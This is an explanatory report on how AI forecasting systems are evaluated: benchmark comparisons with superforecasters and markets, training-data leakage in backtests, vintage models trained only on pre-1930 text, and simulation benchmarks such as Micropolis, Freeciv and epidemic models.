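The market price accounts for nearly all the apparent skill of ordinary models, which would have done better by copying it exactly. Cassi and the superforecasters both did clearly better than copying the price would have, so the price can't account for their results. The superforecasters could also see the prices, and some used them, including one who wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

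It is less certain whether anyone beat the market. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The test is slightly harsh because it uses the market's price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did clearly better than the market, but chance alone would be expected to produce about two such results among so many entries.

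Dominus takes these two results seriously anyway because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's point of comparison from the start. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it ranked first on mostly the same questions, so luck could have helped it both times.

Cassi's system makes some use of other people's forecasts. An earlier version had a "crowd adjustment", which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. This is fine if the aim is an accurate forecast, and a system can add information to a market without being more accurate than it. *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than the market on a set of heavily traded questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. This is possible whenever the two make different mistakes. If one forecaster is typically off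 by 10 percentage points and another by 12, and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 8.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. The bank did cut rates, which gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0, only slightly better than the 0.0064 the market would have scored at 92%. Without a cut, they would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85, a loss 24 times as large as their gain.

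### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on its site, answer the same new questions as AI forecasters, or bots. The spring 2026 round had 99 shared questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals as a team with a team of ten bots, which it picked by their results on other questions. Both sides were therefore crowds, and the human forecasts were as recent as the AI forecasts.

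For each question with a yes-or-no answer, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability that the humans gave to it. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

| Round | Bots' average score | Statistically significant? |
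|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is a large gap, equivalent to the bots giving the actual outcome a 50% probability when the professionals gave it 61%. A score of −0.26 is equivalent to the bots giving it 70% and the professionals 70.2%.

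The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), so it gives no evidence that they were better. But the result is too imprecise to show that the two teams are equal. The gap and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be about six points in either direction. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784), but the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

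Individually, four professionals still finished above every bot, and six were in the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Ten bots together matched the professionals' team, even though most of its members outscored them. One possible reason is that the professionals see one another's forecasts, so their remaining mistakes are similar and averaging removes fewer of them. Using more bots didn't help, since all 274 together scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots lowered the score.

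The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete individually, has had more attention. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. In September, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time. This is weaker evidence of skill than FutureEval. A season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and telling two good forecasters apart can take hundreds. With so many entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. De Neufville, whose own company's system did well in one such contest, compares these results to exhibition matches.

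### Which horizons anyone has scored

ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the available results come from much shorter periods. For the superforecasters' only round, in July 2024, the position in December 2026 was as follows:

| Time between forecast and outcome | Has it been scored? |
|---|---|
| 7, 30, 90 and 180 days | Yes |
| 1 year | Apparently |
| 3 years | No, due in July 2027 |
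| 5 years | No, due in July 2029 |
| 10 years | No, due in July 2034 |
| Market questions, which resolve at various dates | 57 of 90 by August 2026 |

Karger and colleagues used 422 of the superforecasters' scores on dataset questions, covering four horizons. By August 2026 there were 521 scores. The one-year forecasts, which came due in July 2025, now seem to be included, since the 99 additional scores are about as many as one more horizon would add.

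The AI systems that reached parity have a much shorter record. Cassi's best entry dates from 10 May 2026. When the institute announced the result on 16 July, only the entry's 7-day and 30-day forecasts on dataset questions could have resolved. The entry also included forecasts on market questions, but any that had resolved by then must have done so within about two months. FutureEval's questions also resolve within a few months.

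Market questions that resolve early may also be unusual. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve in 2026 only if it happens, because it can't resolve "no" until 2030. Until the remaining questions resolve, the results will favour forecasters who expect change. About half of all market questions on ForecastBench already have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider their outcomes almost certain.

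Comparing short questions with long ones can be a misleading way to measure how fast accuracy falls as the horizon grows. The blogger niplav examined human forecasts on two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found almost no correlation between how long a question ran and how accurately people answered it (−0.01 and −0.05). Yet on any single question, people generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. The two findings probably differ because people ask different kinds of questions at different ranges, such as which way a close election will go next week or whether something improbable will happen within five years.

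ForecastBench could separate the two effects because it asks each dataset question at all eight horizons. Karger and colleagues averaged the first four horizons together in their main scores, so those scores don't show the decline. Even a clear decline between a week and a year would be a poor guide to forecasts for 2040, because assuming that little will change works much better over a year than over decades.

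Much of what makes current AI systems good at forecasting over months is less useful over decades. Reading Amharic election results helps with a question about this year's Ethiopian election but hardly helps with one about Ethiopia in 2045. Few long-horizon questions have a heavily traded prediction market whose price a system could use as a starting estimate. Superforecasters haven't shown that they can forecast accurately over decades, so matching them isn't strong evidence that an AI system can.

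FutureSearch's system, which gave respiratory infections a 7% chance of halving by 2040, is among the best on short-range questions. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that it ranked first of 163 bots in the summer round of FutureEval in August 2026. The ranking is a good reason to think the system found the relevant clinical trials and properly accounted for past failures, but it gives little evidence about whether the system was right to assume that AI won't transform drug development.

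## Testing AI on past decades, and models trained only on old text

Researchers wouldn't have to wait decades to check an AI system's forecasts if they could test it on decades that are already over. They could tell the system that it is 1950, ask how likely the Soviet Union is to exist in 2000, and grade the answer immediately. Asking a forecaster about past events as if they hadn't happened yet is called a backtest. Economists have long tested statistical models this way. They fit a model to the data up to some year, compare its forecast with what happened next, then move forward a year and repeat.

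An ordinary language model can't be tested fairly this way, because its training text describes the end of the Soviet Union. An economist can refit a small statistical model to data up to 1950 in seconds, but a large language model is trained on trillions of words, and nobody knows how to reliably remove the influence of those written after 1950. Such leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster, spoils even backtests that go back only a year or two.

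### How the answers get in

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model, when its training text supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues point out that this date is meant to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. They asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no record of a specific meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a similar case, in which GPT-5 denied knowing a past outcome but still produced the correct value.

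A system that searches the web can also find the answer there. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but website owners often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the months before the award. One result dated 14 January 2024 mentioned the prize. Correctly dated pages can also hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 brings up articles about American politics, although few people connected the two before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently shows the city's Institute of Virology.

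The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, because a backtest only includes questions whose answers are already known. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if that question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. Other researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, which can make the questions so specific that they suggest the answer. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024.

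A fifty-year backtest can avoid the time traveller's problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed. The Detroit problem is harder to avoid, because anyone writing questions about 1950 to 2000 today knows which subjects turned out to matter.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that a good score, even on a sound test, may not carry over to real forecasting. Question sets reflect what was easy to collect. About half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they examined came from a single database of armed conflicts, and the betting site Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices. Models may also have seen other people's forecasts in training. On one site, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

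### Telling a model to forget

Many researchers tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether this works. In one prompt, the date is 15 May 2005, and the model must not use any knowledge from after May 2002 except three figures: an interest rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. It must then forecast the US central bank's interest rate a year ahead.

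The model Kimi-K2 answered 5.0%. It explained that the bank usually raises rates in quarter-point steps when inflation is too high, and that the bank had eight meetings before May 2006. The bank raised the rate by a quarter point at all eight meetings, to 5%. The explanation sounds reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

To find out, Eliseev and Seleznev gave the model the same figures again but changed the date to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of answers to both prompts, since it has the same information. They collected 100 answers to each prompt for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and repeated this for inflation and growth. None of the three leading open models they tested passed.

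A model might fail the test without having used later knowledge. The year 2030 might change the answers by itself, for example because it appears so often in science fiction. The researchers checked this by allowing the models to use everything up to August 2025 and moving the supposed date as far as 2035. The answers mostly changed much less than they had between real and fake dates, so leakage is the likelier explanation.

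Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might do better in a backtest than in real use. Its training data includes speeches, market reports and policy debates from early 2005, which the model can legitimately use to forecast 2006. The data will contain far less about the months just before a real forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias.

A little leakage can distort a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the actual outcome. The squared error then shrinks to

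(1 − w)²

of its honest value. Suppose a model would honestly have given 60% to something that happened, which scores 0.16. If a faint memory moves it halfway to certainty, it says 80% and scores 0.04, so half the leaked information has removed three quarters of the error. The formula also implies that leakage helps most where an honest forecast would have been badly wrong and people wrote a lot about the event afterwards. Over fifty years, that describes wars, revolutions and major inventions, which are the events a long-horizon test most needs to include.

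The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still showed the pattern that the check treats as a sign of leakage, because models legitimately have more information about the period around their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from leakage. One remedy is to compare the model with a similar one that wasn't trained on text about the period in question. This works over a few months, since companies release models with different cutoffs. Over fifty years, the comparison model's training text would have to end in 1976, which would make it too different from a modern model to be useful.

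### Sealing the archive

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prevent leakage through web searches. They saved about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and let models search only those written before the forecast date. They then asked nine models 216 Polymarket questions. The models were all older than the questions, so they couldn't have learned the answers in training either.

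Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. But searching made the models less accurate about entertainment. Most of those questions asked whether a certain song would top the US charts that week, and the answer was nearly always no. The models usually predicted no without the archive, but when they searched it, they found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence that the song would reach number one.

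The choice of questions may have made the results look better than they should. Ye and colleagues kept only questions on which the archive had strong evidence, and their software rated that evidence by how well it supported what happened. This probably removed some questions with surprising outcomes. They also selected almost equal numbers of questions that resolved "yes" and "no", although 83% of the original questions had resolved "no".

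More such tests have followed, including *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). The second lets forecasters use only information that was already public on the date of the forecast. A forecaster in early April, for example, can't use the growth figure for January to March, because statisticians haven't published it yet.

None of this helps much with long horizons. In *Hindcast*, the typical forecast date was only 23 days before the market closed. A sealed archive from 1976 would be easy enough to assemble, but the model searching it would still have read about later events in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a world whose history no model has read, or by training a model only on old text.

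### Models that have read only old text

In a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed building vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen year. He suggested training one on text up to 2019 and asking it about the years to 2024, including how the pandemic would develop once the first reports had come in. A model trained on text up to 1900 could answer questions about the next fifty years, and researchers could grade its answers immediately.

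Evans expected cost and a shortage of text to be the main difficulties. A leading model might need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train. He suggested producing more text by having another model paraphrase the old text, ideally a model that was itself trained only on old text. He also thought some leakage of later knowledge was unavoidable, because people decide what to preserve according to what they later find important.

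The largest vintage model so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they trained it on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the 1930 cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything up to then.

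As a first test of how well talkie predicts the future, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how improbable each one was under the model. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the sentence's probability p. Its surprise in bits is log₂(1/p), so each extra bit means the sentence was half as likely. Dividing by the sentence's length in bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters, makes short and long sentences comparable. A 100-character sentence with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰ has a surprise of 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte.

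Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, on the history website Active History, objects that the announcement doesn't give researchers what they need to reproduce the test.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Language Model from 1913*, and did publish their materials. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other vintage models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise was higher for events after each model's cutoff, whereas for an ordinary modern model it was about equal across all periods. But the rise began shortly before the cutoffs, so the lack of later text in training can't fully explain it. One possible reason is that the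 collections contain little text from the last years before the cutoff. Most of TypewriterLM's text, for example, dates from 1800 to 1900.

Other vintage models are smaller. Economic historians have built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes Polish models whose training text stops at 1918, the largest with 349 million parameters. The talkie team planned to release a model in summer 2026 that would be about as capable as GPT-3, but apparently hasn't yet.

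### Why surprise is not a forecast

The surprise measured in the talkie result mostly reflects how hard a sentence's wording is to predict, including details such as names, rather than how hard the event was to foresee. The result is therefore a poor measure of how forecasting gets worse with distance, and the levelling-off doesn't show that 1990 was as easy to foresee from 1930 as 1970 was. A model could predict with certainty that somebody would walk on the Moon in 1969 and still give a low probability to the sentence "Neil Armstrong walks on the Moon", because it couldn't predict the name. Roughly, the probability of a sentence is the probability of the event times the probability that somebody would describe it in those words.

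The event itself adds little to the total surprise. Giving an event a 1% chance instead of 50% adds log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits, which is less than 0.06 bits per byte over a 100-character sentence. New words can add far more. Kocur found that his largest model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for vocabulary from after 1918 than for vocabulary from the model's own period. At that rate, a single new ten-letter word would add 31 bits. Surprise may therefore have levelled off simply because the language of 1970 was already about as unfamiliar as that of 1990.

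The test also includes only events that happened. A model that assigned high probability to every dramatic sentence would get a low surprise score, even if it assigned equally high probability to disasters that never came. To measure forecasting, researchers would have to ask for the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and include many questions where the answer was no.

No one seems to have run such a test on events decades after the cutoff yet. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting only as a future use of their model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model represents its own period rather than how well it forecasts. One question, for example, asks what an Indian historian would have written in 1922 about the origins of Western education in India. On these questions, talkie got better Brier scores than the modern models scored in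 the same way.

Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports an anecdote in which one user got talkie to predict a world war in 1936, and also that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. The war prediction isn't good evidence of foresight, because some facts about the Second World War had leaked into talkie's training text.

### Leaks, bad scans and the wrong year

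Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove text from after 1930, but it missed some. When they asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who was elected in 1932, and listed laws from his New Deal. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training text through wrongly dated documents or a modern editor's introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

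The leaks look small, but the test used to measure them could miss some. Luo and colleagues questioned the vintage models about particular events and their dates. No model got more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff fully right, or more than 0.9% when the date was ignored. The models also did poorly on events before their cutoffs. The version of talkie adapted for conversation got 34.5% of these fully right, and the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2%. A model that does this poorly on earlier events may have been trained on text about a later event and still be unable to describe it. Zhang and Stadie's formula shows that even a faint trace of a later event can improve a forecast considerably.

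Scanning errors make the models weaker. All text from before 1931 has to be scanned from paper, and standard scanning software garbles much of it. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text typed out by hand. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

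A model trained on old books also has to learn to answer questions, and modern AI can influence it at this stage. The talkie team started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used one version of Claude to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie answered in lists, in the style of a modern website. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this influence by using only answers whose words came from a historical source, apart from common ones like "the", but modern models still helped write and select the questions.

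Vintage models are also unreliable about the date. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was around 1860. One copy gave James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. A forecast meant to cover fifty years might therefore cover 120. Testers could state the date in the question and add a summary of recent news, but they would have to check that the model used this information.

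The biggest obstacle may be that vintage models aren't very capable. On a test of school science questions, talkie got 56% right, while a modern model less than a third of its size got 77%. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. But even the much stronger models of 2024 were no better at forecasting than the general public. If testers can rule out leakage, good forecasts from a vintage model would be much more informative than bad ones, which may only show that weak models forecast badly.

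### What a fair fifty-year test would need

The questions would have to come from a rule that somebody could have followed at the time. As a past counterpart to the question about respiratory infections, researchers could ask a 1930 model whether the American death rate from pneumonia and influenza would halve by 1950. The rate did halve, with the help of sulfa drugs and penicillin, but anyone who picks this question today probably does so because they know about penicillin. It would be fairer to take every cause of death in the official tables for 1930 and ask whether its rate would halve within twenty years. This would include cancer and heart disease, whose death rates rose.

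Hindsight can also enter through the instructions. Someone who tells a model trained only on text up to 1930 to consider another great war is giving it a hint. Researchers could reduce this problem by developing their method on one period and publishing it before testing it on another. But they can't keep the answers secret, because the history of the 20th century is public.

The test would also need baselines from the period. Researchers could compare the model with simple rules applied to the data up to 1930, such as assuming no change, extending the trend or using the base rate. They should also compare it with predictions published at the time. Its training data probably includes many of these, and if it merely repeats them, it should get no credit for doing better than a simple rule. Superforecasters can't provide a baseline because, like ordinary language models, they know how the century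 turned out.

The test would also need several cutoff years, so that one world war doesn't decide the result. But the years since 1876 contain only three separate fifty-year periods. If each counted as about 20 independent questions, like the decade in the earlier illustration, the three would provide about 60. Assuming the same variation between questions as in that illustration, two forecasters' average Brier scores would have to differ by nearly 0.04 to reach statistical significance. That is more than the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench in 2024.

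Twenty-year questions would be more practical, since seven separate periods fit between 1886 and 2026. They would require seven models, but Evans has suggested a cheaper way to make them. Developers could train one model on text in chronological order and save a copy at each cutoff. The early copies would be the weakest because they would have been trained on the least text.

Such a test would measure the accuracy of vintage models, which are much weaker than the systems people consult today. It could still compare forecasting methods, such as whether a model does better over twenty years by starting from the base rate or from the recent trend. Levine and colleagues also want to measure how accuracy improves as vintage models get larger and how it declines at longer horizons. If larger models were better over a few months but no better over twenty years, that would be a strong reason to doubt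 that recent progress in short-range forecasting extends to questions about 2040.

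## Testing causal questions in simulated worlds and social experiments

A backtest can score forecasts of what happened, but someone choosing a policy also needs to know what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe both outcomes in real history. They can in a simulated world, by returning to a saved moment, changing one thing and running the simulation again.

### A correct forecast that misleads about causes

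Alexander uses American elections to illustrate the problem. Suppose somebody asks in 2025 how likely the economy is to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. Voters tend to blame a bad economy on the president's party, so the Democrats are more likely to win in 2026 if the economy is already bad. The economy may then well stay bad in 2027 whoever wins.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in 2026, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% if the economy was bad in 2026 and 20% if it was good. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy in 2027 are about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. A forecaster who gave these numbers in many such elections would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who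 voted Republican because of them would be making a mistake, since the winner has no effect on the economy.

The difference disappears if the forecaster answers separately for a bad and a good economy in 2026, because the chance is then 70% or 20% whoever wins. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of such conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method requires a list of everything that affects both the election and the economy, and the list must leave out the election's consequences. For instance, if the winners would cut spending, a forecaster who holds spending fixed removes part of the election's effect.

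In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch recommends its causal forecasts for choices that customers make themselves, such as how much to fund a project, and conditional forecasts for everything else. But in the forum post *Forecasting*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argues that trying to isolate a policy's effect is hardly forecasting, because a world in which only one policy changes can never come about.

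AI systems may not even be good at ordinary conditional questions. According to Alexander, the institute tested this in about late 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse on these questions than on plain forecasts, apparently because they didn't fully understand conditions. In November 2026 the experts expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. They hoped to measure this better within a few months.

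### Running the same world a thousand times

The institute has also built a benchmark that can score conditional and causal questions immediately. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when an American intelligence research agency proposed testing forecasters on computer-played games of *Civilization*. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, apply it to language models as follows:

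1. They run a simulated world and pause it, for example a city after 20 years.
2. A program writes a report on the world's current state and its history so far. The model sees only this report.
3. They ask the model about the world's future, such as whether the city will have a nuclear meltdown in the next ten years.
4. They continue the world from the same moment 1,000 times, with different random events each time. If 30 of the runs contain a meltdown, they take its true probability to be 3%.
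5. To test a causal question, they change one thing at the start, such as adding a vaccination campaign, and run the changed world 1,000 times too.

They can then compare the model's forecast with the true probability instead of a single outcome. If the model says f and the true probability is q, the excess Brier score is

(f − q)².

Suppose the true probability, q, is 30% and the model says 50%. The excess is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The average gap is the same with ordinary Brier scores, where the model would average 0.25 and a forecaster who knew q would average 0.21. But in any single history, there is a 30% chance that the event happens, and then the better forecaster loses, scoring 0.49 against the model's 0.25. Scoring against q removes this luck, so it takes far fewer questions to tell two forecasters apart. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of q would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage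 points.

Even an ideal forecaster might not get an excess of zero, because the runs start from the complete saved world and the report omits part of it.

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable, in three simulators. They usually requested each model's lowest reasoning setting, and eight models did no reasoning in the epidemic tests. The models couldn't search for more information. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the best forecasting systems could do.

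The models were compared with simple rules, most of which use results from other worlds in the same simulator, such as how often the same event happened in the other cities.

| Questions | Simple rule | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City game, true probability 5–95% | Always say 50% | 23 of 24 |
| | Base rate in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City game, true probability up to 5% | Always say 5% | 0 of 24 |
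| | Base rate in other cities | 16 of 24 |
| Strategy game, true probability 5–95% | Always say 50% | 0 of 24 |
| | Base rate in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, true probability up to 5% | Always say 5% | 0 of 24 |
| | Base rate in other games | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game, after learning a new fact | Base rate, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic without a vaccine | Infections in other epidemics | 19 of 24 |
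| | Textbook equation | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic with a vaccine | Infections in other epidemics, ignoring the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

### Rare disasters in a city

The city game is Micropolis, a free version of the 1989 game SimCity. Lee and colleagues ran 15 cities without a mayor, so nobody built anything or changed taxes. They asked about events over the next three to ten years of game time. The rare events included train crashes and nuclear meltdowns.

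Every model overestimated the probability of the rare events, which averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked for forecasts.

Part of this error comes from how the questions were chosen. A question went into the rare group because its event had turned out to be rare, which a forecaster couldn't know for certain. Forecasts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low will look too high on a group chosen this way. In the strategy game, for example, even the base rates averaged 17% on rare events whose true probability averaged 2%. The rule of always forecasting 5% had an unfair advantage because it relied on knowing that every event in the group was rare. An average forecast of 30% is still a bad error, and a government that took it seriously would spend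 far too much on preventing unlikely disasters.

### Wars between five civilizations

The strategy game is Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*. In it, five computer-controlled civilizations build cities, make discoveries and fight wars. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60 and asked about events up to turn 210, such as whether one civilization would capture a city from another.

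On the 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the best model's average excess was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for base rates and 0.075 for always saying 50%. Always saying 50% did so well partly because the researchers had spread the true probabilities evenly across the range. But the models' forecasts also correlated only weakly with the true probabilities, at 0.19. No single model got above 0.27, while base rates reached 0.47.

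The models mostly underestimated how likely events were, with forecasts averaging 31% for events whose true probability averaged 50%. By turn 60 hardly anyone had captured a city or completed a wonder (a great monument), and little in the report indicated how common this would become. The base rates came from seven other games that had already run to turn 210, so they reflected the later upheavals. Someone forecasting the effects of AI on society can use a report on current conditions, but has no comparable societies in which the later effects have already happened.

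Low reasoning settings probably don't explain much of this failure. Lee and colleagues raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 questions. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than answering 50% to every question.

The researchers also tested conditional forecasts. After a model had answered a question, they told it one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that two civilizations had gone to war, and asked again. The correct answer was how often the event happened in the runs where the fact was true. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised them by the wrong amount, so on average their second forecasts were no better than their first.

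The models did worst when the new fact and the question were about the same quantity, such as when they were told that a civilization had lost three cities and then asked how many it would have. But most of their error came from the first forecast. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the new fact and then ignored the fact would have had an excess of 0.015, while the models averaged 0.119.

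These questions are conditional rather than causal. A civilization may go to war because it is already strong, so runs with a war may also differ from runs without one in other ways. An earlier paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), describes a June pilot that intervened in the game directly by changing a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. On average, nine models forecast the changed worlds better when told about the change. But in a separate check of the change to a republic, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360. The paper describes the pilot as a demonstration, and it is too small to show whether models understand such interventions.

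### A vaccine in an epidemic

The clearest causal test uses Starsim, a program that simulates how a disease spreads from person to person. Lee and colleagues created four simulated populations of 5,000 people, with a disease that spread at a different speed in each. On day 20, the AI models received a report and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or 60. In some versions, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would get a vaccine on day 21, which would cut their risk of infection per exposure by 95%.

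Every model that answered all the vaccine questions beat the rule that ignores the vaccine. This is a low bar, because anyone who knows that vaccines prevent infections should clear it. Only seven models beat a textbook equation on the forecasts without a vaccine. The equation needs only numbers that were in the report:

new infections per day = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × infectious people × share of people still susceptible.

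In the slowest epidemic, people had 6 contacts a day and a 3% chance of infection at each contact with an infectious person. On day 20, 327 people were infectious, and 4,569 of the 5,000 had never caught the disease. The equation gives 6 × 0.03 × 327 × 0.914, or about 54 new infections on the next day. The disease lasts ten days on average, so about 33 people would recover that day, and the epidemic would keep growing. Repeating this calculation up to day 40 or 60 gives a forecast within 12% of the true median in all four populations.

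If half the population gets the vaccine, the average risk falls by 0.5 × 95%, or 47.5%, and new infections drop from 54 to about 28. That is fewer than the 33 recoveries, so the epidemic starts to shrink.

Even this test doesn't score a model's estimate of the vaccine's effect. Suppose there would be 1,200 infections without the vaccine and 600 with it. A model that forecasts 1,000 and 600 gets full marks for the world with the vaccine, but its forecasts imply that the vaccine prevents 400 infections instead of 600. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mix the two skills. They could score the difference directly, since they have run both worlds.

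### Growth that outruns the forecast, or stops

Forecasts of quantities got worse at longer horizons in all three simulators. In the city game, the average error, adjusted for city size, rose from 0.028 after three years to 0.050 after ten. In the strategy game, the average error more than doubled between turn 90 and turn 210. In the epidemic with a vaccine, it rose from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60.

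In the strategy game, the models' long-range forecasts tended to be too low. For each quantity, the models gave a 75th percentile, a number that the outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, the outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time.

Lee and colleagues found the same failure in real data. They gave 28 models the first weeks of measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, and asked them to predict case counts later in the season. At 20 weeks, the outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 82.3% of the time.

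An earlier paper by the same team, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), attributed forecasting failures to the opposite error. In the strategy game, more capable models forecast better than weaker ones 30 turns ahead but worse 210 turns ahead. The same pattern appeared with measles, COVID-19 and house prices. More capable models were better at recognising accelerating growth and raised their upper estimates accordingly, so those estimates were much too high when the growth stopped. The more capable models did better on artificial series that rose in a straight line before a crash.

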